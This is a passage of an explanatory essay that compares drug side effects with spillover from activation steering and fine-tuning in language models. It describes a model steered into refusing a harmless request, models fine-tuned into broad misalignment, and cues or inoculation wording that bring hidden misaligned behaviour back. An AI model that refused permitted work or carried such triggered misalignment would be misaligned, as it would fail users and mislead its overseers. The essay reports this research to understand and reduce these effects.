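| | Antipsychotic score | Steering forecast |
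|---|---|---|
| Component | A receptor | One number in the later layer's activation |
| Action | How tightly the drug binds the receptor, adjusted for dose | How much steering should change that number |
| Sensitivity | The genetic estimate of the receptor's effect on a trait | The weight that the behaviour's probe gives to that number |

The match is rough, because the antipsychotic score uses a logarithmic scale for binding and ignores signs, whereas the steering forecast keeps them.

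In any system where an intervention changes some components smoothly and a behaviour depends smoothly on those components, the chain rule of calculus gives this formula for small enough interventions. The shared formula is therefore not evidence that brains and networks work alike. They can still differ in how large an intervention can be before the formula fails, and in whether values measured in one person or model hold in another.

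### When large terms cancel

Suppose a drug acts on two receptor populations with strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, and a behaviour has sensitivities of +0.5 to the first and −1.0 to the second. The effect is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10

If the second action is really 0.60, the effect is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, and a forecast of +0.10 has the wrong sign. Much smaller errors can also reverse the sign. If the first term is really 15% smaller and the second 15% larger, the effect is slightly negative. Elmore and colleagues note that published binding values for the same drug and receptor sometimes vary widely, so errors of this size are likely.

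The same arithmetic applies to two feature directions. Suppose their overlap is 0.375 and a developer raises the first feature by 0.8. Interference then shifts the second feature's reading by 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. With the same sensitivities as before, the behaviour changes by +0.10. If the overlap were 0.75, that reading would shift by 0.6 and the behaviour would change by −0.20.

Cancellation may explain a puzzling result about serotonin in monkeys, reviewed in *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* (Cools and Arnsten, 2021). The upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, is essential for working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds. Depleting serotonin there had no effect on working memory. But a drug that activates only the 5-HT2A receptor made neurons respond more selectively to the location the monkey was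 remembering, and a drug that blocks the receptor had the opposite effect. Cools and Arnsten conclude that a depletion experiment can show no effect even when the individual receptors matter.

### Inverted-U curves

If the actions and sensitivities are fixed, doubling every action doubles the effect. But doubling a drug's dose does not double its action on every receptor, because receptors fill up. Treat the 0.8 and 0.3 in the example as the fractions of each receptor that the drug occupies, and apply the occupancy formula, c / (c + K), to other doses:

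| Dose | First receptor occupied | Second receptor occupied | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 50% | 10% | +0.15 |
| Half | 67% | 18% | +0.16 |
| Original | 80% | 30% | +0.10 |
| Double | 89% | 46% | −0.02 |
| Four times | 94% | 63% | −0.16 |

The effect rises, falls and then changes sign, although the sensitivities never change. Pharmacologists call this shape an inverted U.

Noradrenaline, a neuromodulator involved in alertness and stress, appears to work this way in the prefrontal cortex. At moderate levels it acts mainly on the α2A receptor, which binds it tightly and strengthens the connections that working memory needs. Under stress its level rises enough to activate the α1 receptor, which binds it less tightly and weakens those connections. In recordings from monkeys, low doses of atomoxetine, a drug that raises noradrenaline, increased the firing of working-memory neurons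 through α2A receptors, and slightly higher doses reduced it through α1 receptors. A forecaster can still use the sum here by calculating each action separately for each dose.

Dopamine is harder to fit because a single receptor, D1, can produce the whole inverted U. Moderate activation of D1 helps neurons keep firing after a cue has disappeared. Strong activation opens nearby potassium channels, and the firing collapses. The sensitivity to D1 changes sign as D1 activation rises. Blocking D1 in the prefrontal cortex impaired monkeys' working memory under ordinary conditions, but a D1 blocker could reverse the impairment caused by uncontrollable stress, so no single value of s_kj can give both results.

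The best level also depends on the task. Cools and Arnsten suggest that strong D1 activation, which narrows what the neurons represent, may suit precise work, such as solving a mathematics problem, while broader representations may suit creative work. If they are right, a dose that improves one ability could impair another, even though both depend on the same receptor in the same region.

### The same drug in different people

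On an inverted U, a drug's effect depends on where a person starts. Suppose performance is 1 − (x − 1)², where x is the person's dopamine level, and a drug adds 0.4 to that level:

| Level before the drug | Performance before | Performance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.99 | +0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.84 | −0.16 |

The average change is only +0.03, so a trial that reported averages might show almost no effect, even though the drug helped one person and harmed another.

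Experiments with bromocriptine, which activates D2 and related dopamine receptors, show this pattern. It tends to improve thinking in people whose working memory is poor without the drug and to worsen it in people whose working memory is good. In one experiment, it also made volunteers more distractible. They memorised three faces, saw a distracting picture 11.1 seconds later, and after another 11.1 seconds judged whether another face was one of the three. Bromocriptine increased the number of extra errors they made when the distracting picture was a face rather than a scene. A newer drug that partially activates D1 improved people's ability to learn that a reward had moved, but only at higher doses and only in those with low working memory.

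A baseline measurement can therefore improve a forecast. Researchers have predicted the effects of several dopamine drugs from brain scans of dopamine production, or from variants of genes such as COMT, which encodes an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. A working memory test is a cheaper substitute for a scan, but the evidence that working memory reflects dopamine production comes from two small studies, and Cools and Arnsten call for larger ones.

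People also differ in how many receptors they have. Researchers measured D1 receptors with PET and brain activity with fMRI at the same time in 29 healthy volunteers. During a working-memory task, volunteers with fewer D1 receptors in the cortex showed greater separation between the network that handles tasks and the one that handles internal thoughts. The same dose could therefore have different effects even in two people with identical dopamine levels.

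### Adaptation during treatment

The values in the formula can also change during treatment. For example, feedback through 5-HT1A receptors partly offsets a first dose of an SSRI. A common explanation of why SSRIs take weeks to relieve depression is that these receptors gradually become less responsive. With invented numbers, blocking the transporter might add 1.0 to the serotonin outside the cells while the feedback subtracts 0.8, for a net rise of 0.2. If the feedback weakened to 0.2 over several weeks, the net rise at the same dose would be 0.8, four times the forecast based on the first day.

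Adaptation can be hard to distinguish from the problem it offsets. PET scans have shown more D1 receptors in the prefrontal cortex of people with schizophrenia, along with poorer working memory. The researchers interpreted the extra receptors as compensation for a long-term shortage of dopamine signalling. Cools and Arnsten point out that the extra receptors could instead reflect excessive D1 signalling. These interpretations have opposite implications for a drug that activates D1.

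### Several modulators acting together

Neuromodulators can also make individuals more alike. In *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, Schneider, Cronin and colleagues (2024) studied the fast rhythm of the crab's stomach ganglion in 15 animals. Cutting the nerve that supplies the ganglion's natural modulators roughly doubled the variation in the rhythm's speed between animals. They then bathed the ganglion in one, two or three peptides (small proteins that act as modulators), keeping the total concentration the same.

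When the total peptide concentration was 30 nanomolar, each added peptide made the animals more alike in rhythm speed and in the timing of each neuron's bursts. This did not happen at 1 nanomolar, which barely affects the circuit, or at 1,000 nanomolar, which saturates it. The statistical tests for speed and timing compared averages across conditions and did not test whether variation between animals changed, so the best evidence for the effect is that most of the pattern recurred in a second set of 25 animals.

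The formula suggests an explanation. If an animal's sensitivities to the three peptides vary independently, splitting the dose equally among them averages out some of the variation. The spread between animals should fall by a factor of √3, to about 58% of its value with a single peptide.

A second experiment counts against this explanation. One of the neurons, LP, has receptors for all three peptides, so averaging should make it more consistent between animals even in isolation. But additional peptides did not reduce the variation between animals when LP's connections were blocked. This may be because all three peptides open the same ion channel, so an animal with unusually many of these channels would respond strongly to all of them.

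In *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output*, Schneider, Itani and colleagues (2022) found that a saturating dose of peptide still made isolated LP neurons more alike than they were with no peptide. The further benefit of combining peptides seems to come from interactions between neurons, which a sum over separate components leaves out.

If human circuits behave the same way, a drug's effect would depend on which other modulators are present. According to a talk summary on World Wide (2026), which lists neuroscience seminars, the more modulators act on a circuit, the less its activity may depend on which ones they are. Changing one modulator might then matter less where several overlap, but this evidence comes from crabs.

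### Scaling and switching

A change in a neuromodulator can also put a neuron into a different mode. EBRAINS's *A new modelling framework reveals how neuromodulators reshape brain activity* describes a study by Guarino, Carannante and Destexhe, who fitted one kind of mathematical model to recordings from seven types of neuron under five neuromodulators. They found that some modulators scaled a neuron's existing activity up or down, and others switched it to a different pattern. The formula can describe scaling but not switching, because in a switch little changes until the neuron reaches a threshold.

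Language models also seem to have switches. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations in four open models along circular paths and measured how far apart neighbouring points were a few layers later. Activations from ordinary text lay in basins, regions where the layers pushed neighbouring points closer together. Barriers, where the layers spread points apart, separated the basins. A small push within a basin therefore tends to shrink through the layers, while a push across a barrier can have a large effect.

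In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers fell into separate basins. Pushing the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. In another experiment, which steered a model from English to Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each activation so that it landed in the Chinese basin produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than using a fixed strength.

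A model can also recover from steering mid-answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used features from a sparse autoencoder to push models off topic. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering continued. The researchers identified 26 features that seem to contribute, and switching them off reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. This recovery resembles the brain's compensation for a drug, but it happens within one answer and leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot build up over weeks of use.

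### How far steering stays linear

Steering effects are close to linear over a limited range of strengths. Ong and colleagues tested whether each prompt's scores changed linearly with strength, using only strengths at which the steered text stayed coherent. They counted text as coherent if its perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is to a model, rose by at most 20% when measured with the unsteered model. A straight line fitted significantly badly in 12%, 20% and 23% of cases on the three models, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Allowing for a curve typically explained only another 6 to 8 percentage points of the variance. Each test used just 20 answers, so it could have missed some curves.

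The effects level off outside such a range. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found an S-shaped response when steering models towards a long time horizon. The probability of a long horizon reached one half at a strength of 0.33 when time references were explicit and 0.47 when they were implicit. At a strength of 1 it was close to certain in both conditions, so further steering could hardly increase it.

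Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived such curves mathematically for a simplified language model. They assumed that each concept is a separate set of words and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Under these assumptions, the probability of the intended concept follows an S-shaped curve, but the probabilities of most individual words rise and then fall. This looks like an inverted U but has a different cause. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so as stronger steering makes a few words more likely, the rest become less likely. Words outside the intended concept peak earlier than words within it, so some side effects may fade as the intended effect grows.

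General damage to the model grows differently. For small strengths, the increase in prediction error is approximately

damage ≈ c · α²

where c is a positive constant. There is no term in α alone because training has already brought the error to a minimum, so a small step in either direction raises it only slightly. If a strength of 1 produces an intended effect of 1 and damage of 0.1, a strength of 3 produces an effect of about 3 and damage of about 0.9. A linear formula fitted near zero would miss this damage completely.

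Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models. The damage curve had the expected shape near zero in all of them, and the S-shape for the intended concept mostly held, although steering sometimes produced strings of punctuation instead. At extreme strengths, the output depended only on the steering vector, not the prompt. With a vector for joy, for example, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

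### Variation between prompts

A steering vector can also have different effects on different prompts. Tan and colleagues (2024) reported that vectors that worked on average often had little effect on individual prompts, or the opposite of the intended effect. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated the cause using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. In an earlier workshop paper from the same project, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved between 3% and 50% of answers the wrong way, depending on the question set.

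Steering was more reliable when the pairs of prompts used to build the vector all differed in roughly the same direction. If they differ in many directions, their average represents none of them well. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for some behaviours. A developer can check how closely the pairs agree before steering, much as a doctor might test a patient's working memory before prescribing a dopamine drug.

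These results concern the intended behaviour. For side effects, Ong and colleagues found that the average over many prompts was fairly stable. When they split the prompts in half and measured the matrix on each half, the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and at least 99% of the 100 largest effects had the same sign in both. But differences in a side effect between situations, such as coding and emotional support, were much less reproducible, with a correlation of 0.28 on Gemma-3-4B. A developer who needs to know the side effects in one situation would have to measure them there with many more prompts.

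### Copies of one model

Copies of a model have identical weights, so a side effect measured in one should appear in all of them. But even a single copy can give different answers to the same prompt, partly because models usually choose each token with some randomness. Developers can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token, but small differences remain because computers round numbers as they add them.

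Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a server that processes several users' requests together may change the order of additions depending on how many requests there are. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the small difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

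*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test varied by more than ten percentage points between runs that should have been identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of hardware and batch size and found that increasing the precision of each number from 16 to 32 bits nearly eliminated variation in the probability of the top token. Software that always adds numbers in the same order can make the outputs identical. Developers can therefore remove this kind of variation, unlike the differences between patients in pharmacology, but doing so slows the model down.

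### Differences between models

Each model needs its own measurements. Usable steering strengths reached at most ±0.06 on Gemma-3-4B but at least ±0.3 on Qwen2.5-7B, even though Ong and colleagues had scaled the strengths to make layers comparable. A strength that has a barely noticeable effect on one model could therefore make another produce gibberish.

Later training can change a model's sensitivity too. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Afterward, steering with emotions had 21% more effect on Gemma-2 and 33% more on Llama-3.2, but only 1% more on Qwen2.5.

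Training can even create a new side effect. Hahm and colleagues trained models on invented documents that linked pairs of traits, such as an interest in quantum mechanics and a wish to conquer humanity. In Qwen3.5-9B, steering towards the first trait of a pair could then bring out the second. Without that training, the second trait never appeared at any layer or steering strength they tested. A developer who fine-tunes a model therefore cannot assume that earlier measurements of steering's side effects still hold.

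### What researchers can measure

Researchers can obtain the values in the formula much more directly for a network than for a person:

| What a forecast needs | In a network | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| The action on each component | Record every activation with and without the intervention | Scan the few receptors that have a suitable tracer |
| The sensitivity to each component | Change one component and run the model again | Infer it from drugs, genes and animal experiments |
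| The starting state | Restore it exactly | Estimate it, since it varies with sleep, stress and earlier treatment |
| The result without the intervention | Run the same prompt without it | Compare with other people or another day |

A drug trial comes closest to resetting a person when it gives each volunteer the drug and a placebo on different days, as Crockett and colleagues did in their first citalopram study. But volunteers remember the first session, and some drugs take weeks to leave the body.

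A developer with access to every number still has to work out which components to put in the formula. A receptor is a distinct molecule that pharmacologists can name and isolate, but a feature is a direction that researchers have to find, and different methods find different ones. The sensitivities are also hard to estimate, and they were the main weakness of the forecast by Ong and colleagues. But a developer can refit them to steered answers in hours or days. To do the same for a drug, researchers would have to give it to people and wait for side effects.

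## Does a more selective intervention remove the spillover?

Better aim should remove the side effects that come from imprecise action and leave those that come from shared use. In the formula from the previous section, a perfectly selective intervention acts on one component, m, and has no action on any other. Its effect on behaviour j is then just

a_im · s_mj

so any remaining side effect comes from the other uses of m. The comparison is only fair if both interventions have the same intended effect, because a weaker intervention usually has weaker side effects too. A side effect that persists may also mean that the aim is still imperfect.

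### Drugs for a single receptor subtype

Norfenfluramine, the fen-phen metabolite that damages heart valves through the 5-HT2B receptor, also reduces appetite by activating 5-HT2C. Chemists therefore looked for a drug that would activate only 5-HT2C. One result was lorcaserin, which is about 100-fold selective for 5-HT2C over 5-HT2B.

In 2010, Steven Smith and colleagues published a trial of lorcaserin in 3,182 overweight patients. After a year, patients on the drug had lost an average of 5.8 kg, compared with 2.2 kg on placebo. Heart scans of 2,472 patients showed no increase in valve disease, although a small increase would have been hard to detect. The valve damage from fen-phen was therefore due to poor selectivity, and a more selective drug largely or entirely avoided it.

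Lorcaserin still caused headaches, dizziness and nausea. These could come from 5-HT2C receptors in other circuits or from weak binding to other receptors, and the trial data don't show which. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2020, after a larger trial found cancer in 7.7% of patients who took it and 7.1% of those on placebo. Nobody has established whether the drug caused the difference or, if it did, how.

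The antipsychotic amisulpride acts mainly on the dopamine D2 and D3 receptors, so it avoids many of the effects that clozapine has through other receptors. But it raises the hormone prolactin more than most antipsychotics do, which can stop menstruation and cause breast milk to flow. Dopamine normally limits prolactin release through D2 receptors in the pituitary gland, and the drug must also block D2 receptors to treat psychosis. Because this side effect comes from shared use of the D2 receptor, a drug that was even more selective for D2 would have the same problem.

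Selectivity can also remove the benefit. Clozapine binds the dopamine D4 receptor more tightly than D2, and some researchers suspected that D4 explained its unusual effectiveness. But a drug that selectively blocked D4 did no better than placebo in a 1997 trial of 38 patients with schizophrenia, so D4 was apparently the wrong target, at least on its own.

### Receptors built into chosen cells

A drug that spared the pituitary but reached D2 receptors elsewhere would avoid the rise in prolactin. In animals, researchers can achieve this kind of selectivity by changing the cells instead of the drug. In 2007 Bryan Roth's laboratory described human muscarinic receptors mutated to respond to clozapine-N-oxide instead of acetylcholine. Clozapine-N-oxide has little effect of its own at suitable doses. When researchers give the gene for such a receptor to one type of cell, the compound still spreads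 through the whole body but mainly affects the cells that carry the receptor. Depending on its version, the receptor excites or silences the cell.

In 2011, Russell Ray, Susan Dymecki and colleagues bred mice in which only serotonin neurons carried a silencing version of the receptor, then injected clozapine-N-oxide. The mice's breathing increased less than before when carbon dioxide built up, and their body temperature fell sharply before recovering. So silencing only one type of cell still changed two vital functions.

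Part of this apparent shared use was imprecise action at a finer level. In 2014 Dymecki's group silenced subsets of serotonin neurons one at a time, sorting them by their origin in the embryo. One subset was specialised for the breathing response. Its axons reach the brain areas that sense carbon dioxide but not those that drive the breathing muscles. Some of serotonin's functions therefore belong to different neurons, which a drug aimed at "serotonin neurons" would affect together.

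The method is hard to use in people. Mice can inherit the gene, but a patient would need a virus to deliver it, usually by injection into the brain, along with a genetic switch that works only in the right cells. The receptor would have to keep working for years without provoking an immune response. The activating drug has to be selective too. In 2017 researchers found that clozapine-N-oxide barely enters the brain and that the body converts some of it to clozapine, which does enter and activates the engineered receptor. Clozapine also binds dozens of natural receptors, so at high doses the method could cause the side effects it was designed to avoid. Chemists have since made more selective activating drugs.

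### Perpendicular steering directions

In a language model, an obvious way to improve the aim of steering is to remove the overlap between directions. Bhandari and colleagues did this for the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered two models up and down each trait, and another model scored the answers for all five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average differences between steering up and steering down, ignoring signs:

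| Model | Directions | Intended trait | Most affected other trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | Perpendicular | 3.14 | 2.86 |
| Ministral-8B | Original | 2.40 | 2.62 |
| Ministral-8B | Perpendicular | 2.34 | 2.24 |

Making the directions perpendicular reduced the largest side effect by only 7% on Llama and 15% on Ministral. Whether or not the directions overlapped, steering one trait changed some other trait about as much as the intended one.

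Ong and colleagues forecast the effect of steering trait i on behaviour j as (W v_i) · r_j, which suggests why spillover can persist even when the steering directions are perpendicular. Perpendicular directions make v_i · v_j zero, but this does not constrain r_j, the vector that detects behaviour j. Suppose the directions for traits A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), W leaves vectors unchanged, and the vector that detects B is (0.7, 0.7). Steering A then raises B by 0.7, as much as steering B does.

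Overlap between these five directions was therefore not the main cause of the spillover. The traits may still depend on a common feature, which Bhandari and colleagues describe as a broader social axis. Each direction may also contain something unintended, such as a cheerful tone, that affects the scores for several traits. The judging model may contribute too, if it tends to score agreeable answers as open and conscientious.

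Answers were less fluent with perpendicular directions. Fluency scores fell from 5.0 to 4.4 for answers steered towards openness, and from 3.8 to 2.8 for answers steered away from it. The higher scores come from an earlier paper by the same group, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), so differences in procedure may explain some of the drop. That paper also found that strict perpendicularity substantially weakened steering. The table shows no such weakening on average, perhaps because the later study used a different method to separate the directions.

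*PERSONA* (2026) steered a model to be more nervous and also measured carelessness, which had a correlation of 0.60 with nervousness. The nervousness score rose by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by only 15.4, although nobody had made the two directions perpendicular. This is only one pair of traits, but together with the previous result it shows that removing overlap is neither sufficient nor always necessary for selective steering.

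Choosing a different layer is not a general solution either, because it changes the interference without removing it. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the same two directions can be nearly perpendicular in one layer and strongly opposed in another.

The examples used to build the directions may matter more than the directions' geometry. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy, the two traits behind the warm chatbots' errors. Perpendicular directions gave clearer results, but the training examples were a problem. The researchers had designed each example to show only one trait, yet hardly any were warm without also being sycophantic. A direction built from such data will contain both traits. The resulting spillover is imprecise action, which better examples might remove.

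### Steering with the least collateral change

Making five directions perpendicular protects only those five, but a model has a great many other features. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, tried to protect all of them at once. Let h be the original activation, d the target direction and x the steered activation, each scaled to length one. They fix the strength of steering by requiring

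d · x = α

Many activations meet this requirement. From these, the method picks the one with the smallest collateral damage, which is the average of

(f · (x − h))²

over all other features f. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so the researchers estimate the damage from activations on ordinary text. A change costs more along directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, the first of which is the target, and changing the third does nine times as much damage as changing the second. Let h be (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α be 0.6. An older method called Slerp rotates h straight towards the target and gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The damage from changing the last two numbers is 0.12² + 9 × 0.16², or about 0.24. The activation (0.6, 0.33, 0.73) does only about 0.12 damage, because it changes the second number more and the third less.

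Both activations raise the first number by 0.6, so any other behaviour that depends on that number will change by the same amount under either method. This part of the spillover comes from shared use, and no choice of x can reduce it while the strength stays the same.

Nguyen and colleagues tested four models, measuring how often steering produced the intended behaviour and how well the models still did on six standard tests. At the same success rate, their method was up to 20% more accurate than plain vector addition, and it slowed the models by at most 4%.

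Its advantage over Slerp was much smaller. Averaged over all steering strengths, its accuracy was between 0.25 points lower and 0.33 points higher, and it produced the intended behaviour more often in three of the four models, by at most 2.1 points. The six tests had 100 questions each, so 0.33 points is about two questions. Like the new method, Slerp keeps the activation at its original length, but it ignores other features. Most of the gain over plain addition therefore probably comes from preserving the length rather than from avoiding particular features.

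These results show that much of the general damage from plain steering comes from its imprecision. They are weaker evidence about spillover between behaviours, because the tests covered knowledge and reasoning. On one model, collateral damage was negatively correlated with accuracy on all six tests, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Some correlation was expected, though, because stronger steering both increases the damage and reduces accuracy.

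### A penalty that keeps fine-tuning narrow

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

The first attempt mixed good advice on other subjects into the training data. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. With one bad example to twelve good ones, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

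A direct penalty worked better. They trained the model to reduce

error on the bad medical advice + β · KL

where KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on other subjects have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how much this counts. With a large β, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones.

With a smaller β, some models also gave no misaligned answers, but broad misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes that training had made. The penalty had only made the general change too weak to show in their answers.

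Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions using three kinds of small addition to the model: a single steering vector and two sets of extra weights. The general solution fitted the medical training data better, and its best fit usually required a smaller change to the model. It was also more stable. When they added random noise to the learned changes, the narrow solution's error rose faster. When they removed the penalty from a narrowly trained model and continued training, it became broadly misaligned.

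The generally misaligned model is better at giving bad medical advice than the narrow model. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that this is because the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The error on an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Suppose the general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90 on every question, for an average error of 0.11. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer 0.95 on 95% of questions, but misclassifies the other 5% as non-medical and gives the bad answer only 0.01 on those. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its average error is also higher, at 0.28.

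A commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions. Another replied that small doubts are enough, since a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental. The explanation is still a hypothesis. Another comment was that a model trained with an extra penalty should fit the data less well, so the difference in error is not surprising in itself. The return to broad misalignment after the penalty was lifted is stronger evidence, because the model could then have used either solution.

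Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used no penalty. They tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset, and none improved broad alignment without raising training error.

The narrow model shows that a model can give bad medical advice without being broadly misaligned. The spillover in ordinary fine-tuning probably still comes from shared use, because training strengthens a general component that many harmful behaviours depend on. Orgad and colleagues' experiment, in which models without certain weights still learned the narrow behaviour, also supports this explanation. A developer can avoid this kind of spillover by forcing the model to use a different component, but must know which other behaviours to protect, and later training may undo the change.

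### Inoculation prompting

Another method changes the training prompts instead of the training objective. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a sentence to each training example that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave that sentence out after training. In their simplest experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

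They explain this by how surprising the training answers are. Training raises each answer token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the added instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.8, 1 − p falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so training does less to make the model speak Spanish in general.

To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by three datasets, including one of harmless but eccentric tastes in art and music, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction of this kind lowered the rate of misaligned answers in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

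The benefit depends on the instruction's wording. An instruction of similar length and style that did not mention the bad behaviour had no benefit. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate study with the same name, instructions that drew more of the bad behaviour from the original model generally worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. Developers can therefore test how much bad behaviour each instruction draws out before training, though Anthropic warns that this is a noisy guide to how well the instruction will work.

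The developer must also know which trait to name in the instruction. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained models on the outputs of another model that had a hidden preference for a certain animal. The instruction suppressed the preference only when it was specific enough, so the method may fail against a kind of misalignment that nobody has identified.

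The most serious limit is that the unwanted behaviour can return. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, added cues from the training data to the test prompts, such as a request to format the answer as Python code. They examined several ways of reducing misalignment from insecure code:

| Method | Model | Misaligned without a cue | Misaligned with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
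| Mix 20% insecure code with harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mix 90% insecure code with harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Train on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Say that the insecure code is for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The teaching dataset was one of the controls that had seemed harmless in the original study of emergent misalignment.

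Inoculated models had the same weakness. Some gave misaligned answers when the prompt only told them to be "maximally truth-seeking". In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the models said they were Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in that format. With the inoculation "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most did so rarely or never, but repeating that instruction in the test prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, produced substantial rates. These figures depend on the wording of the inoculation, and a different one worked much better.

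Training a model on its own answers helped in some cases. After inoculated training on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of test questions when the inoculation was present, compared with 21.6% after the same training on another model's wrong answers. Training on its own answers also removed the effect of instructions similar or opposite to the inoculation. The same approach did little for Qwen3-32B.

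Replacing the instruction with an invented word doesn't remove the spillover. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a prompt that mentioned quarantine raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the behaviour returned most strongly when a prompt produced activations close to those of the inoculated training prompts. Similar wording predicted its return less well, so a developer who searches only for similar phrases may miss some triggers.

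Some of the apparent benefit may not depend on the instruction's content. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can stop a learned trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. This can suppress wanted traits too. The content still matters, since instructions to show the bad trait reduce misalignment more than placebo instructions do.

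Suppressing a behaviour also does not teach its opposite. In *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, inoculated models rarely learned to correct a user's false claim, which is what a developer would want instead of agreement.

Inoculation therefore seems to affect when a model uses a harmful component more than it affects how many behaviours depend on that component. When a cue brings the misalignment back, the model shows a broad set of misaligned behaviours, including some that never appeared in training, which is what we would expect if these behaviours share a component. But the cue might instead activate several separately learned habits at once, and behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.
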